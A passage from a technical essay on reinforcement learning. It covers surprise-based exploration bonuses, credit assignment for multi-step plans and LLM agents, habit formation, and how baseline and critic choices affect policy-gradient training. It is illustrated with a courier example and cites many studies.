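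Achiam and Sastry reply that the bonus matters mostly early on, before the agent knows its surroundings well, and that the agent may already have found the real rewards by the time only noise can surprise it. They also tested a different bonus, for learning progress, which is the log-probability the model assigns to an outcome after some training minus the log-probability it assigned before. If the model starts by assigning each picture a probability of 1/64 and learns that the correct probability is 1/8, the agent receives a bonus of 3 bits for the improvement and nothing after that.

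In theory, learning progress is the better measure. It is close to Bayesian surprise, which distinguished the veteran courier from the newcomer. But it did worse in the experiments. In one task the model learned the environment so quickly that the bonus dropped to zero before the agent had solved anything, and in another the bonus produced too little exploration. Achiam and Sastry's first reply seems to have been right for the tasks they chose, but none of those tasks included a noisy screen built to trap the agent.

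### The dark room

The matching objection to surprise minimisation is that an agent could find a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. In Hugessen and colleagues' maze, which never changed, the surprise-minimising agent likewise stood still. An agent rewarded for surprise explored the maze and reached the goal, but in the butterfly game it learned to avoid catching anything.

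| Reward for the agent | Noisy screen | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Minus surprise | Leaves | Stays |
| Plus surprise | Stays | Leaves |
| Learning progress | No bonus once it knows the odds | No bonus once it knows the room |

One reply is that most environments disturb an agent even when it does nothing. In Tetris, which researchers have also used to test surprise minimisation, the blocks keep falling whatever the player does, and the player has to keep clearing rows to survive. This reply works for Tetris but not for the maze.

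Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that decides before each game whether to seek or avoid surprise. It favours the choice that makes the variety of situations it meets differ most from the variety a randomly acting agent meets. It learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid it in a large butterfly field, where it caught more than half of the butterflies. In a small field, both choices changed the variety about equally, and the agent settled on seeking surprise, which meant avoiding the butterflies. The rule can therefore favour behaviour that has a large effect but isn't useful.

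A different reply comes from active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that measure surprise against the outcomes they prefer, not just the ones they usually get. If an animal's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, it will find a dark room without food very surprising, at 3.3 bits for every hungry moment. The theory also gives agents a reason to seek information, so they explore even when they don't prefer any outcome to another.

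This answers the objection, but mostly by reintroducing reward. Sajid and colleagues set the probability of an outcome in proportion to $e$ raised to its utility, so each extra unit of utility lowers the surprise by one unit. They accept that a reward function can be read as this kind of preference, but add that their agents try to match a preferred mix of outcomes rather than pursue only the best one. Their agents can also learn preferences from the outcomes they reach. As the paper acknowledges, such an agent may settle into behaviour that earns very little reward, which sounds a lot like staying in a dark room.

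The simplest protection is to keep an ordinary reward in the rule and make the surprise penalty small relative to it. A courier who stays at home earns 0 and is never surprised. In Sumiya and Katahira's model, the shortcut is still worth 25(1 − $d$), which is more than 0 whenever $d$ is below 1, so even a courier who dislikes surprises will go out to work.

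## Deciding which part of a failed plan to demote

A plan often fails because of only one or two steps, and the rest may be worth keeping. Working out how much credit or blame each step deserves for the outcome is called credit assignment.

Suppose a delivery now earns a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late, so the expected reward is the chance of arriving on time. The courier sets out with an estimated chance of 0.80, finds a narrow lane blocked, and delivers late.

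| Step | Estimated success afterwards | Whole-plan score | Step-by-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the van | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 2. Take the ring road | 0.85 | −0.80 | +0.05 |
| 3. Cross the bridge | 0.85 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 4. Turn into the lane | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| 5. Try another street | 0 (late) | −0.80 | −0.10 |

Whole-plan scoring subtracts the first estimate from the outcome and assigns the result to every step. The last column shows the undiscounted temporal-difference error, which is each estimate minus the one before it. These errors always add up to the outcome minus the first estimate, which is −0.80 here, and nearly all of that comes from step four.

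Whole-plan scoring gives the ring road the right score on average, even though it looks unfair. After step two, 85% of trips succeed and give the ring road +0.20, while the other 15% give it −0.80. The average is 0.17 − 0.12 = +0.05, the same as the step-by-step error. But single trips vary so much that the courier would need about 200 of them to tell +0.05 from zero. The method's advantage is that it needs only the outcome and one baseline.

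Step-by-step errors are reliable only when the critic's estimate is good at every step. If the estimate stays at 0.85 until the parcel arrives late, step four gets an error of 0 and step five gets −0.85, even though step five was only an attempt to rescue the trip.

Accurate estimates can mislead too, because the drop at step four reflects both the courier's choice and the state of the lane that day. If the lane is clear on nine days in ten, with a 0.95 chance of success, and blocked on the other, with a 0.10 chance, then turning into it succeeds with probability 0.865, slightly higher than the 0.85 before the turn. The errors for that step average +0.015 over many trips, so the lane should stay in the plan, but a learner that reacts strongly to a single error of −0.75 will drop it.

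### Spreading an error backwards

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. Each step leaves a trace that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ with every later step, and each new error updates all the earlier steps in proportion to their remaining traces. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, use an eligibility trace to model people who make two choices in a row. The error after the second choice, multiplied by $\lambda$, also updates the first. Without the trace, a reward could not affect the first choice on the next trial.

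With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the courier's five steps get −0.075, −0.15, −0.40, −0.80 and −0.10. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the step-by-step errors, and setting it to 1 compares the outcome with the estimate just before each step. The trace helps when the critic's estimate drops late. In the case where the whole drop of 0.85 came at step five, half of it would still reach step four. But the trace also assigns some blame to the bridge and the ring road, which didn't cause the failure.

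Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method for training language models, blends errors over several steps in this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO-λ, a variant of GRPO that builds the traces from the probabilities of individual tokens and so doesn't need a critic.

### Scoring the steps of an answer

For a language model, a step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole turn in a longer task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and explains why the problem has grown. A hard mathematics answer may run to 30,000 tokens, but an agent that browses the web or writes software may take more than 100 turns and use several hundred thousand tokens. If the agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, whole-plan scoring gives the same penalty to the dozens of correct actions that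 followed.

One remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Labeling the training examples by hand is slow. Zhang describes a faster method, Math-Shepherd, that samples several continuations from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

The ranking of solutions also depends on how the learner combines the step scores. The usual approach values a step by the sum of the scores from that step on, which rewards a model for adding safe steps. A five-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 totals 3.7, while a four-step solution with 0.9 throughout totals 3.6, so the flawed solution is rated higher. A method called PURE uses the lowest remaining score instead, which gives the flawed solution 0.1 and the other 0.9. That seems right for a proof, which one bad step can ruin. It fits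 less well where a later step can repair an earlier mistake, as the courier's detour might have done.

### Fresh attempts from the middle

A process reward model is still a learned judge, and its scores can be wrong. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) avoids learned judges by measuring each step's value directly. It cuts an answer off after a step, has the model finish it nine times, and uses the average reward as the estimate of success from that point. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The model is not trained on the extra attempts.

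This works neatly for text because adding a token to an answer has only one possible result, the longer answer. No outside luck enters between the action and the next situation, so the change in true value is exactly the advantage of the step. (The blocked lane broke this link for the courier.)

Nine attempts give a rough estimate. In the five-step plan, the measured change at step two would be 0.05, give or take about 0.18, so the method couldn't tell whether that step helped. The change at step four would be −0.75, give or take about 0.16, which is large enough to detect clearly. Rough estimates may be enough if most steps hardly matter, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in their models' answers had little or no advantage over the one before.

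Experiments compared VinePPO with ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Measuring five points takes 45 extra attempts, so each round of training took up to five times as long with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and about two thirds of the time with the larger. It also beat the whole-plan rules GRPO and RLOO.

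Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 attempts from each step to get a nearly exact value, then tested whether PPO's critic could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training it did little better than chance. Its estimates also got worse later in the solution, where the attempts became more reliable. Yet the critic looked well trained by the standard measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variation in returns. It had probably learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help compare two steps of the same solution. A critic can therefore supply a decent baseline for a whole plan and still be nearly useless for finding the step that made it fail.

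### Runs that nobody can rewind

An agent can make fresh attempts from the middle of a plan only if it can return to that point. The courier can't return to the bridge nine times on the same morning, and an agent can't unsend an email.

Even text is hard to rewind exactly. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) studied methods that assign credit to a token by replacing it, letting the model continue, and checking whether the final answer changes. These methods restart the model by giving it the earlier text again, which doesn't restore exactly the same internal state. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, two replays from the same saved state disagreed about the credit in 9% to 23% of cases, and restarting from text added another 14 to 28 percentage points. Averaging many attempts should reduce the disagreement between replays from the same state, but it can't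 remove a consistent difference between the restarted state and the original.

Records alone may not show even whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that can be adapted to the courier. Suppose a dispatcher phones on half the mornings and tells the courier to take the lane. The courier takes the main street on the other mornings, and every parcel arrives on time. The log records the road and the result but not the phone calls. Perhaps the lane always works, and the main street would have failed on the mornings with a call. Or perhaps the main street always works, and the lane would have failed on the mornings without one. The log would be the same in both cases, however many trips it contained.

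Recent methods for agents mostly keep the whole-run score and adjust how much weight the step scores get. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the step score by the share of the variance in returns that comes from the action itself. If differences between actions contribute a variance of 0.01 and later luck contributes 0.03, the share is a quarter, and a step score of −0.75 shrinks to about −0.19. This kind of correction suits the blocked lane. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements with three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks.

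*Gated-BEPO* (2026) combines an agent's runs into a graph, computes step scores from it, and mixes them with the whole-run score according to its confidence in the step scores. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses surprise to set the mix. It averages the Shannon surprise of the tokens in each response and divides by the average for the run, so a response that scores 2 was twice as surprising as usual. This adds almost no computation because the program already has the probabilities, but it measures how surprising the agent's action was, not how surprising its effect was. For example, an agent that confidently deletes the wrong file gets a low surprise score for that step, even if it mattered most to the outcome.

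### Habits as joined actions

Animals and people may also score some sequences as a single unit. Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012), proposed that habits are actions that practice has joined together, so that the first one sets off the rest. Joining saves the time needed to look around and decide at each step, but sometimes the next action in the sequence will be the wrong one. In their model, the learner joins two actions when

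$$\text{expected loss from not checking} < \bar R\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the time saved and $\bar R$ is the average reward per unit of time.

For example, the courier nearly always turns into the lane after the bridge. On one day in ten, the courier would earn 5 more by taking another street, so turning without looking loses 0.5 per trip on average. Stopping to decide takes a minute. If the courier earns 1 a minute, not stopping saves 1 and loses only 0.5, so crossing the bridge and turning into the lane become one action.

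Once the actions have joined, the courier no longer evaluates the turn. In the model, no prediction error arises inside the sequence, so the estimate of the loss stops changing. If roadworks close the lane, the courier keeps turning into it. The sequence breaks up only after late parcels have pulled average earnings below 0.5 a minute, because the saving is then smaller than the old estimate of the loss. If a much better street opens and the courier still earns as much using the lane, average earnings don't fall and the courier never switches. It therefore makes sense for actions in the model to join slowly, after the learner knows the environment well.

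The outcome of the whole sequence still affects how often an animal performs it, since the insensitivity applies to what happens between the first action and the last. Dezfouli and Balleine cite an experiment in which rats learned to perform two actions in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats performed the sequence that led to it less often.

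Their experiment with rats provides evidence that long practice has this effect. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, some earning 120 rewards and others 360. The experimenters then delivered the sugar water without requiring a press, and each press delayed it by ten seconds. The rats with less training pressed less than a comparison group whose presses made no difference, but the rats with more training did not. A learner that updated its score after every press should have received a string of bad surprises and stopped.

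### Testing the idea in people

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, looked for joined actions in 15 people, who each completed 270 trials. In each trial, a person pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same two keys to play it. Each key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time and the other machine 30% of the time. A play paid off with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these odds changed now and then.

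The most informative trials were those on which the machine differed from the previous one, because a win on one machine is no reason to press the same key on the other. But if people had won on the previous trial and repeated their first press, they also tended to repeat the second. They did so quickly, as if they had chosen both presses at the start. This tendency disappeared after a loss or when they had changed the first press. Models with joined actions fitted the choices better than models in which people evaluated each press separately, and there was a 99% probability that the joined-action models described more of the people.

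Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that joined actions were enough to explain habits in this task, without separate learning about single steps. Morris and Cushman showed that the task couldn't settle whether they were right. Suppose someone presses left, happens to reach the machine that usually follows a right press, and wins. Someone who plans ahead should press right next time. Someone who learns about single steps will press left again because that press came before a win, and someone who scores the two presses as a unit will also press left, remembering only that the pair ended in money.

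To separate the last two, Morris and Cushman replaced the win or loss with an outcome from −5 to +5 points and made the final screen show which machine had produced it. In simulations, a planner who used joined actions could now see where the points came from and no longer favoured the first press that had happened to precede them. The 96 people in their analysis still did, which suggests single-step learning. They also showed the quick repetition of both presses. So people seem to use both methods, and a bad result can lower the score of a single step as well as a sequence.

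Joined actions don't always run to the end either. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people practise a repeating sequence of 12 key presses, with only 600 milliseconds for each press. On some trials, people could choose between the next key in the sequence and another key, one of which was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. Practice biased people toward the next key in the sequence even when it was the worse choice. But for about half of the participants, the best-fitting model weakened this bias when it conflicted with the reward. The evidence for this was modest across the whole group, but it suggests that some people can overrule a habit in well under a second.

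### Repairing the prediction

All these methods assume that the learner knows which outcome belongs to which decision. In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, Wurm, Ernst and Steinhauser tested people who weren't given that information. The 48 participants made two decisions per trial and then saw two coloured scores, without being told which colour belonged to which decision. Their later choices depended more on the score that belonged to each decision than on the other score. In a separate test, they matched choices to colours correctly 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

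Wurm and colleagues fitted these choices with a model that learns under both possible pairings at once and gives more control to the pairing with the smaller prediction errors, whatever their sign. This is a sensible use of unsigned surprise, which selects the better explanation while the signed errors adjust the scores of the choices.

The same idea leads to an alternative to demotion. If a plan failed because of a wrong prediction, the learner can correct the prediction and leave the steps alone. Surprise-Based Learning, a 2008 method for robots, stores rules that consist of conditions, an action and a predicted change. When a prediction fails, the program looks for a difference between that situation and the last one in which the rule worked, then splits the rule in two. The courier's rule "after the bridge, the lane leads to the customer" might become "if there is no market today, the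 lane leads to the customer" and "if there is a market, it doesn't". The robot can then plan with the new rules, even toward a new goal.

Sometimes the cause is an event the learner has no rule for. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) presents FoolMeTwice, a program for such cases. After a surprise, it searches for a history of known events and starting conditions that fits everything it has observed. Each ordinary change to the history adds a penalty of 1, and each gap left unexplained adds 10, so the program infers an unknown event only if known events explain the observations poorly. It then compares the situations in which the event may have happened with those in which it did not, to infer what triggers it.

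In one test, a simulated robot crossed a grid where mud halved its speed. The robot could sense nearby mud but began with no rule that mud would slow it down. In another, satellites broke their lenses by photographing objects that were too bright. In both tests, five practice scenarios gave FoolMeTwice more than 90% of the improvement that complete knowledge would have brought. Demoting each slow route or failed photograph would have taught the program only about those cases, whereas a rule about mud applies to every route on every grid.

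However, the conditions were favourable because neither world involved chance and each had exactly one missing event. FoolMeTwice can't learn rules that depend on continuous quantities, and it may invent an event just because its search ran out of time. It may also find a false explanation among known events and learn nothing.

Whether the courier should repair the prediction or demote the lane depends on why the lane was blocked. If it is blocked on market days, which are one day in ten, a courier who learns this can take the main street on those days and the lane on the rest. If the main street succeeds 85% of the time, the courier delivers on time on 94% of trips, against 86.5% for always taking the lane and 85% for never taking it. If the blockages are random and give no warning, a courier who looks for a rule after a single bad morning may wrongly attribute the blockage to something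 unrelated, such as rain. It is then better to keep a running score for the lane, with updates small enough that one blockage doesn't make the courier abandon it.

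## When the expected reward is set too high or too low

Every method of assigning blame compares a result with an expected reward, or baseline, which may be wrong. When plans are sampled from the current policy, a constant baseline cancels out of the average update. It can still affect a single training run, because each update changes which plans the policy tries next. If the plans come from old logs, the baseline doesn't cancel even on average.

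In both cases, a wrong expectation can leave the learner on the worse road. The bigger danger is expecting too little when it learns from fresh trips and too much when it learns from old ones.

### Expecting too little from fresh trips

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested a learner on a slot machine with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. They set the baseline to −1. Both rewards were higher than that, so every pull promoted the arm just pulled, even if it paid nothing. They did 100 runs of 200 pulls at each of three step sizes. The learner locked onto the worse arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. They call this committal behaviour because the learner commits to whatever it happened to try.

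The learner used the natural policy gradient, which enlarges the updates for improbable choices. Let $p$ be the probability of the better arm, $\alpha$ the step size and $b$ the baseline. The better arm's logit changes by

$$\frac{\alpha(1-b)}{p}\ \text{ after the better arm,} \qquad \frac{\alpha b}{1-p}\ \text{ after the worse arm}$$

The learner pulls the better arm with probability $p$ and the worse one with probability $1-p$, so the average change is $\alpha(1-b) + \alpha b = \alpha$ for any baseline $b$.

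Single runs can still go badly wrong. With $b$ at −1, $\alpha$ at 0.5 and even odds at the start, one pull of the worse arm cuts the probability of the better arm from 50% to 27%, a second cuts it to 16%, and a third to 9%. Each of these pulls makes the next one more likely, and the learner has about a 24% chance of never trying the better arm. The average stays correct because the runs that do find the better arm move toward it faster.

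A high baseline can be just as noisy without causing the problem, so noise alone doesn't explain it. The table shows the change in the better arm's logit when both arms are equally likely to be chosen and the step size is 1.

| Baseline | After the better arm | After the worse arm | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

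With a baseline of 2, both rewards are lower than expected, so each pull demotes the arm just pulled. A learner that keeps pulling the worse arm therefore moves back toward the better one. With a baseline of −1, the same pulls move it further from the better arm.

With a high baseline, the learner may never settle on the better arm, because choosing that arm also makes it less likely to choose it again. If the baseline stays at least 1 above the value that gives the least noisy updates, Chung and colleagues could prove only that the preference for the better arm will at some point exceed any given level, not that it will stay there. A fixed baseline between the two rewards avoids the problems of both high and low baselines, since every update then favours the better arm.

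Another experiment used three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and started from a policy that chose the best arm less than 1% of the time and the worst arm 88% of the time. With the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, some of the 15 runs ended on the arm that paid 0.7. That baseline can drop below 0.7, which makes a reward of 0.7 count as better than expected. Lowering the baseline by 0.5 also left some runs on the wrong arm. Raising it by 0.5 gave the same variance as lowering it, but every run reached the best arm.

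The policy's own average reward also worked as a baseline, though sometimes slowly. Comparing baselines only by their variance misses this advantage. In the earlier example of two plans, the average reward of 0.9 gives noisier updates than the least noisy baseline of 0.1, but makes the learner much less likely to promote a mediocre plan.

The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms, where the nearer goals were worth 0.3 and 0.6 and the furthest was worth 1. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster. With a baseline 1 below the least noisy value, the agent settled on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more but didn't fully converge on the best route.

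A learner can stay stuck on a worse action only if it stops trying the better one. Chung and colleagues proved that any bounded baseline is safe if a separate rule chooses the actions and keeps trying all of them, and the learner uses exact probability ratios to correct for the difference between that rule and its own policy. The proof assumes a single best action and rewards within fixed limits. The smallest probability of trying an action may shrink, but its square times the number of trials must grow without limit. A minimum of one over the cube root of the trial number is large enough (10% at trial 1,000 and 1% at trial 1,000,000), but one over the square root is too small for the proof.

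The ordinary policy gradient is less likely to get stuck permanently, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes nearly certain. In the two-armed problem it eventually reaches the better arm, but with a negative baseline, runs could still stay near the worse arm for a very long time.

### Expecting too much from old trips

Suppose the courier now learns from an old logbook in which half the trips used each road, and makes no correction for having a different policy today. If the courier currently takes the shortcut with probability $p$, the average update to the shortcut's logit is

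$$\tfrac{1}{2}(25-b)(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(20-b)\,p$$

With a baseline of 22.5, the logbook's average fee, this is +1.25 for every $p$, so the courier always moves toward the better road. With a baseline of 10, it is $7.5 - 12.5p$, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.6 and negative when $p$ is above it. The courier therefore ends up taking the shortcut 60% of the time and earns 23 on average, slightly more than the logbook's 22.5.

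With a baseline of 30, the update is $7.5p - 2.5$. If $p$ starts below one third, the update is negative and the courier gives up the better road completely. At $p = 0.2$, for example, the shortcut trips lower the logit by 2 and the main-road trips raise it by 1. The shortcut trips have the larger effect, even though they disappoint the courier less, because the courier rarely chooses the shortcut and unlikely choices have larger gradients.

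Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where this kind of learning ends for any finite number of plans. Their rule, AsymRE, applies REINFORCE to old data with an adjustable baseline and no probability ratios. Let $\mu(y)$ be the share of plan $y$ in the data, $r(y)$ its average reward, and $V^\mu$ the average reward of the data. If the baseline $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the policy converges to

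$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\bigl(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau,\ 0\bigr)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. For the courier with a baseline of 10, $\tau$ is 0 and the shortcut gets 0.5 × 15 / 12.5 = 0.6, as before. This policy never earns less than the data did. Once $V$ reaches $V^\mu$, the policy usually collapses onto a single plan, and above $V^\mu$ the starting policy can determine which one.

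Collapsing onto one plan is fine only if that plan is the best one. In the earlier logbook, the ferry is the best option but appears in only 2% of the trips, so the policy could collapse onto a worse plan. Suppose the courier learns from this logbook until the policy settles, fills a new logbook using that policy, and repeats.

| Baseline | Ferry after one logbook | Shortcut after one logbook | Logbooks until the ferry leads |
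|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 54.1% | 18 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 58.1% | 12 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 5 |
| 22 | 0% | 100% | Never |
| 22.65 | 0% | 100% | Never |

Raising the baseline speeds up learning, but above a certain limit it removes the ferry, and later logbooks can't bring it back. In this example the limit is about 20.75, well below the average fee of 22.65, so a baseline only slightly below average can still remove the ferry. Similarly, in a simulation by Arnal and colleagues with 100 arms, where the data averaged about 0.54, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse final policies than baselines of 0.5 or less.

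They then trained language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The answers came from a copy of the model that was up to 250 training steps out of date. They set the baseline to the group average plus an adjustment, $\delta V$. Accuracy improved as $\delta V$ rose toward 0 from below, but collapsed when $\delta V$ reached or passed 0. All seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with $\delta V = 0$ collapsed, while seven runs with $\delta V = -0.1$ were more stable. The policy's entropy fell faster with higher baselines, the opposite of what happened in Chung's grid with fresh data.

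The language model collapsed at 0, even though the courier did well with a baseline equal to the average. The courier can use one of its two roads forever, but a language model has to answer many different questions with the same parameters, and it can't do that well once its answers have lost their variety.

### A lower baseline as caution

Lowering the baseline also has an interpretation as imitation. The courier's update with a baseline of 10 equals

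$$1.25 + 12.5\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)$$

The first term is the update with the average fee as the baseline. The second pulls $p$ toward one half, the share of trips in the logbook that took the shortcut. Its strength is 12.5, the amount by which the courier lowered the baseline. A baseline of 30 gives $1.25 - 7.5(\tfrac{1}{2} - p)$, where the second term pushes $p$ away from the logbook's share.

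Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, connect this to the pessimism of offline learners, which lower their estimates for plans that the records barely cover. They prove that the version with a lowered baseline does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Without the shift, their guarantee needs data that covers every policy the learner might consider, which is much harder to collect. (They write the shift as a positive number subtracted from the baseline, where Arnal and colleagues add a negative one. Both mean a lower expectation.)

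The proof doesn't quite cover the language-model experiments. It requires a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which the AsymRE objective in those experiments did not include. It also requires each action to have only one possible result. This holds when a model adds a word to its answer, but not when an agent uses a website that may change. The amount by which the proof lowers the baseline shrinks as the data grows. With eight answers to each of 10,000 questions, it is about 0.004, so the proof supports lowering the baseline but not the value of −0.1.

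### Why the safe direction changes

The difference arises because a learner using fresh plans tries a plan less often after demoting it, so the demotions fade out. In a logbook, the plan keeps appearing at the same rate, however unlikely the learner has become to choose it. The table shows the average change in the logit of a plan with an advantage of −10, both when the learner uses fresh plans and when it uses a logbook in which that plan makes up half the entries.

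| Current probability | Fresh plans | Logbook |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| 1% | −0.1 | −4.95 |

Setting the expected reward too low can make the learner promote everything it tries. This is dangerous with fresh plans, because the learner soon stops collecting evidence about the alternatives. A logbook still contains the alternatives, so their promotions balance out at a mixture, such as the courier's 60% and 40%. Setting the expected reward too high is dangerous with old plans, because it causes demotions that don't stop.

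*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOPR, a method for learning from old failures without lowering the baseline. TOPR promotes successes at full strength but multiplies the demotion of each failed plan by the plan's current probability divided by its probability when the data was generated, up to a maximum of 1. In the table, the plan at 1% has a ratio of 0.02, which cuts its demotion from 4.95 to 0.1, the same as with fresh plans.

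In a test on school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, plain REINFORCE improved at first, but by the end of training most of its solutions no longer contained the phrase that introduces the final answer. TOPR reduced the number of these invalid solutions. Training on successes alone was also stable but ended up less accurate than TOPR, so the failures contained useful information.

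Setting the baseline above the average reward can help once the method limits runaway demotions, so TOPR is also a counterexample to any general advice to lower the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline to change the share of the total weight that went to successes, and accuracy peaked when that share was around 10% to 20%. A baseline equal to the average reward gives successes half the weight. In a data set with equal numbers of successes and failures and rewards of 1 and −1, the average is 0, but a 10% share needs a baseline of 0.8 and a 20% share needs 0.6.

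### Critics that start out wrong

Errors in the baseline usually come from how the program estimates the expected reward, and different errors show up differently in the training log.

Engineers often start PPO's critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that such a critic scores the early parts of an answer low because they look incomplete. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 throughout an answer, but the critic predicts 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at four successive points. If the program subtracts each prediction from the final outcome, the average advantages are +0.3, +0.2, +0.1 and 0, although no step changed the chance of success. The program therefore promotes early tokens too much, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that this pushes the model toward shorter answers.

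In the log, answer length and the validation score both fall as soon as training starts. A plot of the average advantage against position in the answer shows the cause, since it slopes down from the first token. The remedy is to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy before letting the policy change. *VAPO* (2025) later adopted the same step.

Yuan and colleagues also switched to training the critic on the full return, because with the usual trace setting of 0.95, less than 1% of the final reward's signal reaches a token 100 places earlier. Together, the two changes raised the score on a school mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

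The most useful number to log is probably explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - \hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

where $G$ is the return and $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic no better than a constant. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's prediction adds noise. *T1* (2026), which trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, reports that an untrained critic began at −33.6, so its errors varied almost 35 times as much as the returns did. It was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. A critic trained in advance was never negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

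In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that during this phase in a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, while gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. To test whether the critic caused these problems, they added random noise to a well-trained critic in another game. The agent got steadily worse as the noise increased, and failed completely at the highest noise level.

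The method takes the expected reward from the critic when explained variance is positive and from the group average otherwise. On the puzzle, its best success rate was 60.4%, against 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO. The differences were smaller on mathematics, where the method reached 41.6%, PPO 37.3% and GRPO 37.9%.

The critic's initialisation also affects training. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a randomly initialised critic made the policy collapse immediately. Either training the critic first or making it predict 0.1 everywhere at the start prevented this. *S3AC* (2026) found that smaller starting values in the critic's final layer reduced its early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Training the critic on answers from policies of different strengths also gave a higher explained variance early on than training it only on the initial policy's answers, but the two critics saw different amounts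 of data and the gap narrowed later.

Explained variance doesn't detect a constant error in a critic's predictions. Lowering every prediction by 0.3 doesn't change the variance of the errors, so the score stays the same. Detecting this error requires also logging the average return minus the average prediction, calculated before the program rescales the advantages. The predictions are too low on average if this difference stays above zero, and too high if it stays below.

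The VinePPO experiments also showed that a critic can predict returns well and still misjudge individual steps. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes one form of this, called value flattening, in which the critic predicts nearly the same value throughout an answer. If every step has the final reward as its target, the critic's average squared error equals the squared error of its mean prediction plus the variance of its predictions within the answer. For example, predictions of 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on a failed answer with reward 0 have an average squared error of 0.325, of which 0.1225 comes from the variance, even though the critic was right to lower its prediction. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimise the loss, so flattening is a problem of learning from limited samples. A very small spread of predictions within each answer is a sign of flattening, even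 when explained variance is high.

### Groups that are too small

Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the expected reward. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the estimate is also biased in groups that mix right and wrong answers, which are the only groups that cause updates.

The program learns only from mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, mixed groups of eight answers average 17.6% correct, so the expected reward is too high on average. If the solve rate is below one in eight, the estimate is too high in every mixed group, because each has at least one correct answer. On easy questions, the estimate is too low on average. A question with a 90% solve rate averages 82.4% correct in mixed groups, so its failures seem less surprising than they should.

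The bias is less serious than it sounds, because leaving out unmixed groups changes the size of a question's average update but not its direction. Yang and colleagues note that the group average is unbiased across all groups, mixed or not. If the program replaces the unmixed groups with new ones, hard questions get more weight per group than they otherwise would. In their experiments, correcting for the bias improved results on five sets of mathematics problems, but the correction also gives hard questions more weight, which may explain the improvement.

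In a log, this would appear as a gap between the solve rate over all groups (10% here) and the rate over mixed groups (17.6%). The log should also record the share of groups that were not mixed. If the program logs only the groups it trains on, hard questions will look easier than they are and easy ones will look harder.

### Answers from an older model

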